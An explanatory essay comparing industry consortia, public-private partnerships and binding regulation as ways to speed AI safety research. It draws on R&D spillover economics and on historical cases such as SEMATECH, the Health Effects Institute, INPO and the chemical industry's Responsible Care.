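# Industry consortia, public-private partnerships and regulation: which delivers AI safety research faster?

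## What is being compared, and how to measure speed

AI safety research is work that finds, measures or reduces the ways AI systems can cause serious harm. It covers tests of what models can do, methods for aligning models with their developers' intentions, and studies of incidents. Much of this work depends on the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they have the models and the chips and employ most of the people who know how the systems behave.

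Even those companies disagree about how to get more of this research sooner. In September 2026, after several industry leaders said AI development needed to slow down, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to help the companies coordinate, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

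There are three main routes. A consortium is a standing body in which several companies, often competitors, pool money, staff or information for a shared purpose. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes one, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and which supports outside research through a fund. In a public-private partnership, a government body and companies jointly fund, staff or supply the work, and no law compels the companies to take part. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation fits this description because it evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Formal regulation means statutes and the binding rules made under them, which a public authority can enforce. An example is California's SB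 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

Some bodies fit more than one of these categories. A self-regulatory organisation sets and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes under a public regulator. FINRA does this for US brokers, under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body counts as regulation if companies have to join it, and as a consortium if they can stay out.

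A law seldom produces research itself, but it can compel companies to disclose what they already know, give outsiders access, or devote resources to safety research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws already require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. A law could go further by compelling access, for instance through mandatory third-party tests. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project proposal that developers devote a minimum share of their computing capacity (compute) to transparent safety research. Enforcing a minimum would require figures that companies have rarely published. Anthropic has begun publishing such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes how the company divides its compute. Safety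 work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Counting papers would make any consortium look more productive than any statute. A fairer comparison records when people outside a company get evidence they can use, and when companies have to act on that evidence.

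### Four measurements

Suppose that five developers propose a joint laboratory to test whether models help people make biological weapons. The laboratory and its dates are invented.

| Measurement | Dates in the invented case | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to founding or adoption | 10 January to 10 July 2024 | 6 months |
| From there to working staff, money or legal force | 10 July to 10 November 2024 | 4 months |
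| From founding or adoption to the first research output | 10 July 2024 to 10 September 2025 | 14 months |
| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | 10 September 2025 to 10 March 2026 | 6 months |

The output here is a published test with results for real models, and the action is a member holding back a model that failed the test. Getting from proposal to action takes 26 months. The four months of hiring are part of the 14 months before the first output, so adding up all the rows would count them twice.

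For a law, the clock runs from the bill's proposal, through its adoption, to the day it takes effect. The first output is the first disclosure, incident report or test result that outsiders can use. The last row needs care because a duty to publish a test result is different from a duty to act on it. A developer can comply fully with a disclosure law, report an alarming result and still release the model.

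The same invented dates can support quite different stories. Someone who counts the launch announcement of July 2024 as a result will credit the laboratory with delivering in six months, although its first usable finding took 20. Changing the start date distorts the measurement just as much. A supporter who counts from the founding gets 20 months to action, while an opponent who counts from an academic's suggestion in March 2022 gets 48. The same choice arises with laws, since a successful bill often follows failed ones. A workable rule is to count from the first public proposal for the particular body or bill and to report earlier attempts separately.

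The reasons for a consortium's speed are harder to establish than its dates. If a legislature had published a draft testing law in November 2023, the five developers might have founded their laboratory to prevent the law from passing. The bill would then be part of the reason the consortium moved quickly, even if it never passed. The threat of regulation has had this effect in nuclear power. Elapsed time alone can't show how much of the speed was due to the bill, so the comparison must also record what lawmakers were doing when the companies agreed.

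### Why competitors underinvest in research that helps everyone

A study might cost $30 million and be worth $12 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $60 million to them together, yet none would pay for it alone. If each paid $6 million, all would come out ahead, but each would do better still by free-riding, which means letting the other four pay and reading the results. Firms can also free-ride by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that they may delay deploying AI to learn from their rivals' experiments.

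How badly this afflicts safety research depends on the kind. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates marginal improvements to established techniques from exploratory work. Companies have put great effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and it remains central to their products. Exploratory research has large costs up front and results that others can easily pick up, and there Trout strongly suspects an undersupply. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and argues for an insurance mandate.)

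Does cooperation cure the problem? The standard starting point is a model of two competing firms by d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Each firm first chooses an amount of research, $x$, and then how much to produce. Research lowers the firm's own unit cost, and some of the benefit leaks to the rival without payment. The spillover, $\beta$, is the leaking fraction: at $\beta=0.2$, research that cuts a firm's own unit cost by one dollar cuts the rival's by 20 cents. Firm $i$'s unit cost is thus

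$$c - x_i - \beta x_j .$$

The market price is $a-bQ$, where $Q$ is the two firms' total output, and research costs each firm $\gamma x_i^2/2$, so every further step is dearer than the last. Once the research is done, competition leads firm $i$ to produce

$$q_i=\frac{(a-c)+(2-\beta)x_i+(2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}.$$

The term to watch is $(2\beta-1)x_j$, the effect of the rival's research on firm $i$. Below $\beta=0.5$ it is negative: the rival's research mostly makes the rival a stronger competitor. Above 0.5 it is positive, because enough leaks across to outweigh that. A firm acting alone ignores what its research does to the other firm, and chooses

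$$x^*=\frac{(a-c)(2-\beta)}{4.5b\gamma-(2-\beta)(1+\beta)}.$$

Firms that set their research jointly, while still competing on sales, count the effect on both. That adds $2\beta-1$ to the $2-\beta$ that each firm already counted, which makes $1+\beta$:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{(a-c)(1+\beta)}{4.5b\gamma-(1+\beta)^2}.$$

The two formulas differ only in that replacement. Cooperation therefore raises research exactly when $1+\beta$ exceeds $2-\beta$, that is, when $\beta$ exceeds one half.

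With $a-c=10$, $b=1$ and $\gamma=2$, each firm's research at $\beta=0.2$ is $18/6.84$, about 2.6, when the firms act alone, and $12/7.56$, about 1.6, when they cooperate. At $\beta=0.8$ it is about 1.8 alone and 3.1 together. In both cases the firms earn more by cooperating, so companies' eagerness to form a research consortium is not evidence that it will increase research. Cooperation also produces less research than would be best for society, which at $\beta=0.2$ is about 4.7 per firm.

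Firms can also partly choose how much of their research spills over. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to the same article, point out that generic, precompetitive research leaks more than applied development, and that spillovers also depend on the terms of the partnership, since integrated laboratories could bring $\beta$ to 1 between the members. By the formula, two companies that start at $\beta=0.2$ and only agree on budgets each cut their research from 2.6 to 1.6, but they each raise it to 4.0 if they share everything ($\beta=1$). What members have to share therefore matters at least as much as joining.

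Safety research partly fits this picture because much of it is generic and some of it is worth little as a secret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a synthesis by AI scientists from several countries, compares such work to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share even though they compete. $\beta$ is probably high for a test for dangerous capabilities and low for a filter tuned to one company's product.

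The 1988 model also fits safety research poorly because it assumes that research pays by cutting the cost of something the firm sells. Safety research often prevents harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Cooperation does not solve this problem, because partners who maximise their joint profit still ignore outsiders' losses. Competition does not always reduce safety investment. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which the firms that build products on a language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's provider may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefits.

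The model leaves out time, and an AI company that spends on safety may lose the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that when the same resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that a catastrophe at one laboratory would hurt all laboratories, but each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan's baseline has three racing companies and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making every company raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. A common limit on capability research, set for the companies' joint benefit, lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is a scenario, and Gan fitted the strength of competition so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, so the ranking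 of the two measures is more reliable than the size of their effects. If the ranking is right, a consortium could double its members' safety research and still leave most of the danger in place.

### The case for each route

Advocates of voluntary cooperation base their case on what AI companies know. Felstead argues that, with governments so far removed from the laboratories, a key lever may lie inside the companies themselves. Rivals that test each other's models can catch problems a model's own developer would miss, and a company that hears of another's near-miss can avoid repeating it. Shared computing power would let smaller developers run tests they could not run alone. None of this needs a statute, which is the main reason advocates expect it to be faster. The usual reply, made in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), is that a voluntary code is only as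 good as its weakest participant and nobody can enforce it.

The argument for partnership is that companies and governments each lack something the other has. The newsletter fathomai, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, credits private firms with technical knowledge and agility but holds that only government can legitimize decisions about which risks a society accepts. In *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), who interviewed technology executives and members of Congress, propose a public-private partnership to set standards and a market of auditors to check compliance. Google's Kent Walker wants an industry-backed standards body under federal oversight, an arrangement he calls "nimble" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). There is some precedent for that speed in cybersecurity. Brookings recalls that when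 legislation stalled in Congress, President Obama used a 2013 executive order to call for voluntary partnerships to define standards. An article in Lawfare argues instead for supervised self-regulation, as in finance, because it regards AI risk as a collective action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off.

Supporters of binding law reply that the reluctant companies are the ones that matter. Gan finds that restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than a rule covering all of them, and Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, hold that only swift action by Congress can restore public trust in AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes mandatory third-party testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that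 could speed up the other three. The government could block models that failed. Amodei concedes that Congress can take several years to act, and that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Law can also create cooperation that companies would not arrange themselves. Trout favours an insurance mandate that would require developers to join a scheme, ideally a mutual insurer they own together, through which they would in effect pay for joint safety research.

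## Research consortia in chips and car exhaust: SEMATECH and the Health Effects Institute

SEMATECH is probably the best-known American research consortium, although it had nothing to do with safety. Fourteen US chip and computer companies formed it in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The Defense Department paid about half of its roughly $200 million annual budget, so it was also a public-private partnership. Like frontier AI developers, its members were competitors with secrets to protect, and government auditors recorded the dates of nearly every step they took. The Health Effects Institute is closer in subject to AI safety research because it studies the harm that exhaust and other air pollution do to people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers fund it jointly.

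### From task force to first chips

Japan overtook the United States as the leading chip producer in 1985. A Pentagon advisory panel compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found Japanese companies ahead in 12 and American ones in 5. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 had already relaxed antitrust law for joint research.

The chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, set up a task force in September 1986 to define a consortium's aims and organisation. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, dates what followed. A start-up team of 14 began work in California in March 1987, and the companies incorporated SEMATECH that August. (Accounts differ a little: Anderson, in *Austin Gives Big Welcome To Sematech*, puts the formation in May.)

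Tech Monitor reported that the association initially planned for 20 to 30 members, each paying 1 percent of its annual sales, with the government adding $125 million a year. The association hoped to have a site by September and to make its first chips in late 1988. On 4 December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to take part, and on 22 December it appropriated $100 million. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did not sign the grant agreement until May 1988, after SEMATECH had promised clearer goals and milestones and agreed to put a fifth of its budget into outside projects.

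SEMATECH invited every state to bid for its factory, and California offered $125 million in incentives. The start-up team cut the list to 12 sites in late 1987. In January 1988 it chose Austin, where Texas supplied land, an office building and a warehouse to convert.

Finding a chief executive took longer. Nobody would take the job until Robert Noyce, an inventor of the integrated circuit, ended up with it "almost by default", as the Los Angeles Times (1991) put it. According to Physics Today, the Senate had cut SEMATECH's 1989 federal grant to $45 million because the consortium had no top executives and was falling behind schedule. When congressional leaders learned that Noyce had agreed to take charge, they told him privately that the full $100 million was all but certain. Noyce started in the summer of 1988, about a year after SEMATECH's incorporation.

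Construction went faster, with contractors finishing the factory in 32 weeks when a similar one typically took two years. In late November 1988 SEMATECH gave its members the factory's complete designs and specifications and held a three-day workshop for more than 200 of their staff. It completed its first chips on 27 March 1989, three days ahead of schedule, though that schedule was later than the association's original one. AT&T already made chips of the same design, so they showed that the factory worked but added little to what the industry knew. The factory designs are better counted as SEMATECH's first output, because six of the 14 members planned to copy them when building or upgrading their own plants.

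### What the members would not share

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house, on a factory where members would develop advanced manufacturing methods together. The factory needed a real process to run, so AT&T supplied the technology for one memory chip, along with partly processed wafers and temporary staff, and IBM supplied the technology for another. But AT&T considered its process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the detailed record of the steps with the other members. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told the auditors that the members would therefore gain nothing from further improvements in the yield, the share of chips that work.

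Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, many of which engineers master by trial and error and struggle to reproduce in another plant. A company with a better process gets more working chips from each wafer and can undercut its competitors. Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated in *Sematech* that most production knowledge stays inside the firm, though a significant fraction spills over. The company whose knowledge would help a consortium most therefore has the most reason to be reluctant to share it.

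Equipment is different because chipmakers buy it from outside suppliers. A better etching machine helps all the members without requiring any of them to reveal its manufacturing process. In its second year SEMATECH turned from joint work on manufacturing processes to projects with American equipment makers. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) attributes the change mainly to members' refusal to share process technology critical to their success in the market. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) gives another reason. An internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from US suppliers, few enough orders to threaten the suppliers' survival. The two explanations are compatible, since the dispute over secrets had left the original programme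 with less to offer and the suppliers' decline gave the consortium an urgent new task.

SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. By 1992 it was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity, and GAO thought SEMATECH might have built a cheaper facility if it had looked carefully at the suppliers in 1987. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, judge that the new aims were more modest than the old ones but produced significant tangible results.

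Secrecy remained a problem because equipment makers now worried that their designs would leak to competing suppliers. SEMATECH therefore moved most projects to the suppliers' premises and generally let them keep the intellectual property. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had shifted from developing advanced processes to giving cash to equipment companies.

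When SEMATECH's members did discuss their manufacturing problems, they often found that they had been keeping similar ones secret. AI developers may well have the same experience. If they behave as the chipmakers did, a joint body will find it easier to build tests and tools that all of them need than to pool methods that make one company's model better than another's.

### Less spending, but perhaps not less research

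In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) describe two ways SEMATECH might have changed its members' total research spending. Spending should rise if members used the consortium to commit themselves to research that benefits everyone but that none would fund alone. If they used it to stop duplicating one another's work, spending should fall.

The two economists collected accounts from 71 US semiconductor firms for 1970 to 1993, 689 yearly observations in all. Six of the firms were SEMATECH members. For firm $i$ in year $t$ they estimated

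$$r_{it}=\delta S_{it}+\rho\, r_{i,t-1}+f_i+y_t+a_{it}+\varepsilon_{it},$$

where $r$ is research spending as a share of sales and $S$ is 1 in the years when the firm was a member and 0 otherwise. The lagged term allows for slow adjustment of budgets. The terms $f$, $y$ and $a$ remove lasting differences between firms, events that hit the whole industry in a given year, and the effects of a firm's age. What remains, $\delta$, is the change that went with membership.

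Most of their estimates put $\delta$ between −1 and −1.8 percentage points. They applied a round figure of 1.4 points to 1991, when the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion. By that calculation, SEMATECH cut research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the whole sample's research.

A cut of that size need not mean less knowledge. Irwin and Klenow suppose that a dollar of SEMATECH research is worth $\theta$ dollars of a member's own. If 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches them, the consortium's budget equals 28 percent of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own research by $28\theta$ percent of its sales and know as much as before, for a net saving of $28\theta-1$ percent after dues. A net saving of 1.4 percent puts $\theta$ at about 0.09. Each consortium dollar would then have replaced about nine cents of research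 at each company, or about $1.20 across all 14.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The sample leaves out eight of the 14 members, and companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from the rest in ways that changed over time. Comparing members with non-members also can't show whether SEMATECH changed the non-members' behaviour. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 members, and five replied. Three said membership had not affected their research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

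Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, later reran the analysis and could not reproduce many of the published results. The article had swapped two sets of estimates. One coefficient published as −1.04 came out at −0.01, but the version that gives larger firms more weight held up at −1.53. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. The margins of error were still very wide after Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data. They conclude, with reservations, that membership probably reduced research spending somewhat. They also argue that a fall in spending would not necessarily mean an end to duplication, because in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, coordination alone can reduce research when spillovers are low.

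When the federal subsidy ended by mutual agreement in 1996, the member companies kept SEMATECH going and paid more into it than before, which is better evidence that they found it useful.

### How consortia come together

SEMATECH's members had a trade association to bring them together and a common rival. *Formation processes of R&D consortia* (Doz, Olk and Ring, 2000) used survey data on 53 consortia to study how much such circumstances matter, and distinguished two paths by which consortia form. On the emergent path, companies that already have similar interests and face the same change in their environment come together on their own. On the engineered path, the companies' interests are further apart, and a convening body has to recruit them. In 2005, Ring, Doz and Olk added a third, embedded path, on which companies build on existing relationships.

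SEMATECH's motive fits the emergent path, though much of its method fits the engineered one. The association's task force wrote the plan, and its start-up team ran the contest for the site. A convening body also influences who joins. SEMATECH charged members 1 percent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so the fee took a larger share of sales from small firms than from the largest. Most of the ten non-members GAO interviewed had stayed out mainly because they could not afford to join.

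How long each path takes is poorly documented. This research classifies the steps and their consequences but gives no reliable figure for the time from proposal to founding. One later case suggests that experience helps. In late 1995 SEMATECH set up a subsidiary with 13 chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan to prepare the industry for larger silicon wafers. The subsidiary used SEMATECH's building, its managers' experience and its system of staff on loan from members, and Ham and colleagues think this may have let it start work sooner. Prospective members had also rejected a budget of up to $100 million a year in favour of an 18-month project costing $26 million. A new joint programme would probably start fastest within an existing body and with a narrow task.

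### Research that both sides would believe

SEMATECH's members had to agree on what was useful. The sponsors of the Health Effects Institute, the EPA and vehicle makers, needed findings that both would accept as true, although they often wanted different answers. In 1977 Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to require vehicle makers to show that their emission controls did not create new health risks. The companies needed research that a regulator would trust, and the EPA needed research that the companies could not dismiss as an opponent's work, so they founded the institute together in 1980.

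The EPA and the vehicle industry each pay about half of the Health Effects Institute's core budget, but a committee of outside scientists chooses the studies through open competitions. A second committee, which has no part in selecting or supervising the studies, reviews each finished one and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the study and commentary together, whichever sponsor the results favour, and recommends no policy. Joint funding makes it hard to accuse either side of buying a result. The second committee guards against scientists going easy on studies they picked themselves, and the duty to publish stops a sponsor from suppressing unfavourable results. By 2000 the institute had supported more than 200 projects this way.

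The arrangement faced its hardest test over fine particles, soot and other specks small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. Harvard's Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. In 1995, a study that used American Cancer Society records on more than half a million people found a difference of 17 percent. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it proposed the first national limits on fine particles in late 1996. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality.

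Harvard then asked the institute to organise an independent check. Harvard and the Cancer Society agreed to open their data to a team that the institute would select by competition, so the critics would get a full examination of the data without receiving it themselves. Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician, led the team. According to the institute, the team first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers, then tested whether the findings held under other statistical models.

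The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) put the excess death rates at 28 and 18 percent, almost exactly the original figures. The team also found that the risk was lower among people with more education and that sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, had its own association with mortality. The work took about three years.

The EPA adopted the limits in July 1997, when the reanalysis was only getting started, so the institute deserves no credit for the rule's speed. The reanalysis probably did make the rule harder to overturn. Trade groups fought the limits as far as the Supreme Court, and a federal appeals court finally upheld them in March 2002. By then the two main studies had been independently scrutinised, though it is hard to tell how much this mattered to the judges. In 2006 the EPA tightened the daily limit from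 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre. An extended analysis of the Cancer Society data for the institute confirmed the risks again in 2009. It also indicated, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009), that deaths from heart disease might be much more common than scientists had thought.

Frontier developers also have reasons not to publish some of the evidence they hold. A body funded by both the developers and a regulator could choose a team to examine it on similar terms. The example gives no reason to expect such a check to be quick.

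### The four measurements

The institute's early history is much less precisely dated than SEMATECH's. For the institute, the table's third row therefore gives both the first research report and the reanalysis, and the figure in the last row is counted from the reanalysis.

| Measurement | SEMATECH | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to founding or adoption | September 1986 to August 1987: 11 months | No firm date for the first proposal; founded in 1980 |
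| From there to working staff, money or legal force | Staff at work before incorporation; federal grant agreement in May 1988: 9 months | Poorly documented |
| From founding or adoption to the first research output | August 1987 to November 1988: 15 months to the factory designs (19 months to the first chips) | 1980 to 1985: about 5 years to the first research report. The reanalysis alone: 1997 to July 2000, about 3 years |
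| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | No duty to use the results; by September 1989, 10 months later, six members planned to copy the factory | No duty on the sponsors. The EPA's limits came 3 years before the reanalysis and were first tightened 6 years after it; they bind companies indirectly, through state plans |

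## Industry safety bodies in nuclear power and chemicals

SEMATECH and the Health Effects Institute produced results that companies were free to ignore. The US nuclear and chemical industries went further, each setting up a programme that asked members to change how they ran their plants. No law required companies to join either. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected its members, while the chemical industry's Responsible Care relied on members' self-reports for its first decade.

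### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. In April, according to the National Academies, the industry formed a committee of eight senior utility executives to coordinate its response. William Lee, the first chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), later told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the utilities had learned they were wrong to equate safety with compliance. Lee dated the idea of an industry safety body to April and May 1979, according to the transcript of that meeting, NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980).

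INPO's founding is usually dated to December 1979. Some accounts treat it as a response to the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* dates its incorporation to before the commission's final report. Either way, the utilities had the idea months before the commission could recommend it.

When Lee spoke, in March 1980, INPO had an $11 million budget for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Of the 64 eligible utilities, 54 had paid and none had refused. INPO's president, Dennis Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus. He had formed two inspection teams and completed one pilot evaluation. He admitted that the teams wouldn't be very qualified at first, and he planned several more pilots before calling anything a real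 inspection.

Each team of six to eight people was to spend a week or two at a plant, reviewing areas including management, training, maintenance and emergency plans. The team would compare the plant with what Wilkinson called benchmarks of excellence. These described the best performance in the industry, rather than the minimum that regulations usually set, so they would rise as the best plants improved. INPO would draw them from its own inspections and from the incident reports that operators already filed. Wilkinson wanted one or two borrowed operators on every team, because they would take what they learned back to their own plants. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

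Wilkinson told the regulators that the inspection results would be part of the public record, but INPO kept them confidential. In a presentation, its former chief executive James Ellis lists confidentiality among the reasons the institute works, along with numerical grades, tough language and industry pressure. INPO briefs a plant's chief executive on the inspection and brings the industry's chief executives together at a conference, where a bad grade is embarrassing. Confidentiality probably makes operators more candid with the inspectors, but it also means that the evidence reaches a company's peers and not the public, who have to take the grades on trust.

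Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. At the 1980 meeting, Lee described a planned industry insurer that would help a utility buy replacement power after an accident. It would pay $2 million a week for a year, starting six months after the accident, and $1 million a week for a second year, about $156 million in total. Lee expected INPO eventually to certify which utilities were eligible. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the grade a plant received later became a factor in its insurance costs. Devanney, a commentator who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Reactor operators seem to have little more choice about joining INPO than brokers have about joining FINRA, which the law requires.

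The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, also requires every licensee to pay an extra premium if any licensee has a major accident. Reddy, who writes on insurance for AI, argues that this gave each operator a reason to monitor the others. One operator's accident also hurts the others politically. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard account of INPO, takes its title from this predicament.

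Finally, INPO was backed by a regulator, the NRC, that could close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO seldom had to involve the NRC in this way. During its first 15 years, it persuaded several companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems. INPO's board consists entirely of utility executives, so the pressure on those companies came from their peers.

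### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

US nuclear plants became much safer by the usual measures. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. By 2000 the median was zero. Over the same period, the reactors' output rose from about 56 percent of capacity to about 88 percent.

Rees, who carried out well over one hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and gives INPO much of the credit for the improvement that followed. Interviews can show how INPO put pressure on a plant, but not what the plant would have done otherwise. There is also no comparison group, because every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO, which was part of what made it strong.

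Other factors may also explain the improvement. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the additional regulation and tougher enforcement that followed the accident. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. INPO's Jeff Place says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utility teams deserve "the bulk of the credit", and he names several other industry organisations that helped. INPO very likely did make a difference, since it got plants to shut that would otherwise have kept running, but how much of the overall improvement it accounts for is unknown.

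Aviation offers a second precedent. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from it and four from nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary safety programmes can serve an important function in AI. In one aviation programme, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA protects the pilot's identity, and a prompt report brings limited immunity for an inadvertent violation (CircleID, *Safe for whom?*). In 1997, industry, labour and government bodies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study safety data together.

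Airlines cooperate on safety partly because passengers who hear of one crash become nervous about flying in general. "We don't compete on safety," according to a speech in *Pillars of Safety* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A US regulator also has to justify a new rule by the deaths it would prevent, which is hard when airlines already have so few. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes voluntary measures as a way around this problem.

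The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the limits of this approach. A 2015 settlement had already required Boeing to adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. After the crashes, a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee included a call for a system "with teeth", because the existing one had too often been in name only.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between companies, so a careful firm could do little about its reputation alone. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October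 1989. (Trellis' *Responsible Care Progress Report 2000* puts the launch in 1988.)

The association's roughly 180 members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out but let them decide how much to achieve. One code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste, and a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for noncompliance. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was one reason for the leniency, because it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

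King and Lenox set out to test whether such a programme could work. One school of thought held that embarrassment, new norms and shared know-how would improve members' behaviour. Another expected companies to join for the good name and then do little. Since 1987 US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA, and King and Lenox used those reports for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that plant $i$'s emissions in year $t$ were

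$$E_{it}=\sum_c w_c\, e_{cit},$$

where $e_{cit}$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ that the plant released. The weight $w_c$ is 1 divided by the size of spill that triggers emergency action. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of industry. The gap between actual and predicted emissions measures how dirty a plant was for its kind, and a firm's improvement is the yearly fall in that gap, averaged across its plants. Like Irwin and Klenow in their study of SEMATECH, they estimated an effect of membership, $\delta$, here controlling for influences such as the firm's size, its existing emissions and how well known it was. (They asked MBA students which company names they recognised.) If the programme sped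 up members' progress, $\delta$ should be positive.

The estimate of $\delta$ was negative. Members started out dirtier than comparable firms, which should have left them easier improvements to make, yet they improved more slowly. In a second version that allowed for lasting differences between firms, $\delta$ was no longer distinguishable from zero. That test was weak because it relied only on firms that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it didn't help.

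The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies that had not joined Responsible Care. One possible explanation is that the program drew outsiders' attention to those companies. Another is that members reported their early emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

As with SEMATECH, the companies that joined may also have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but do not otherwise affect its plants' pollution. Using 1988–2001 data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

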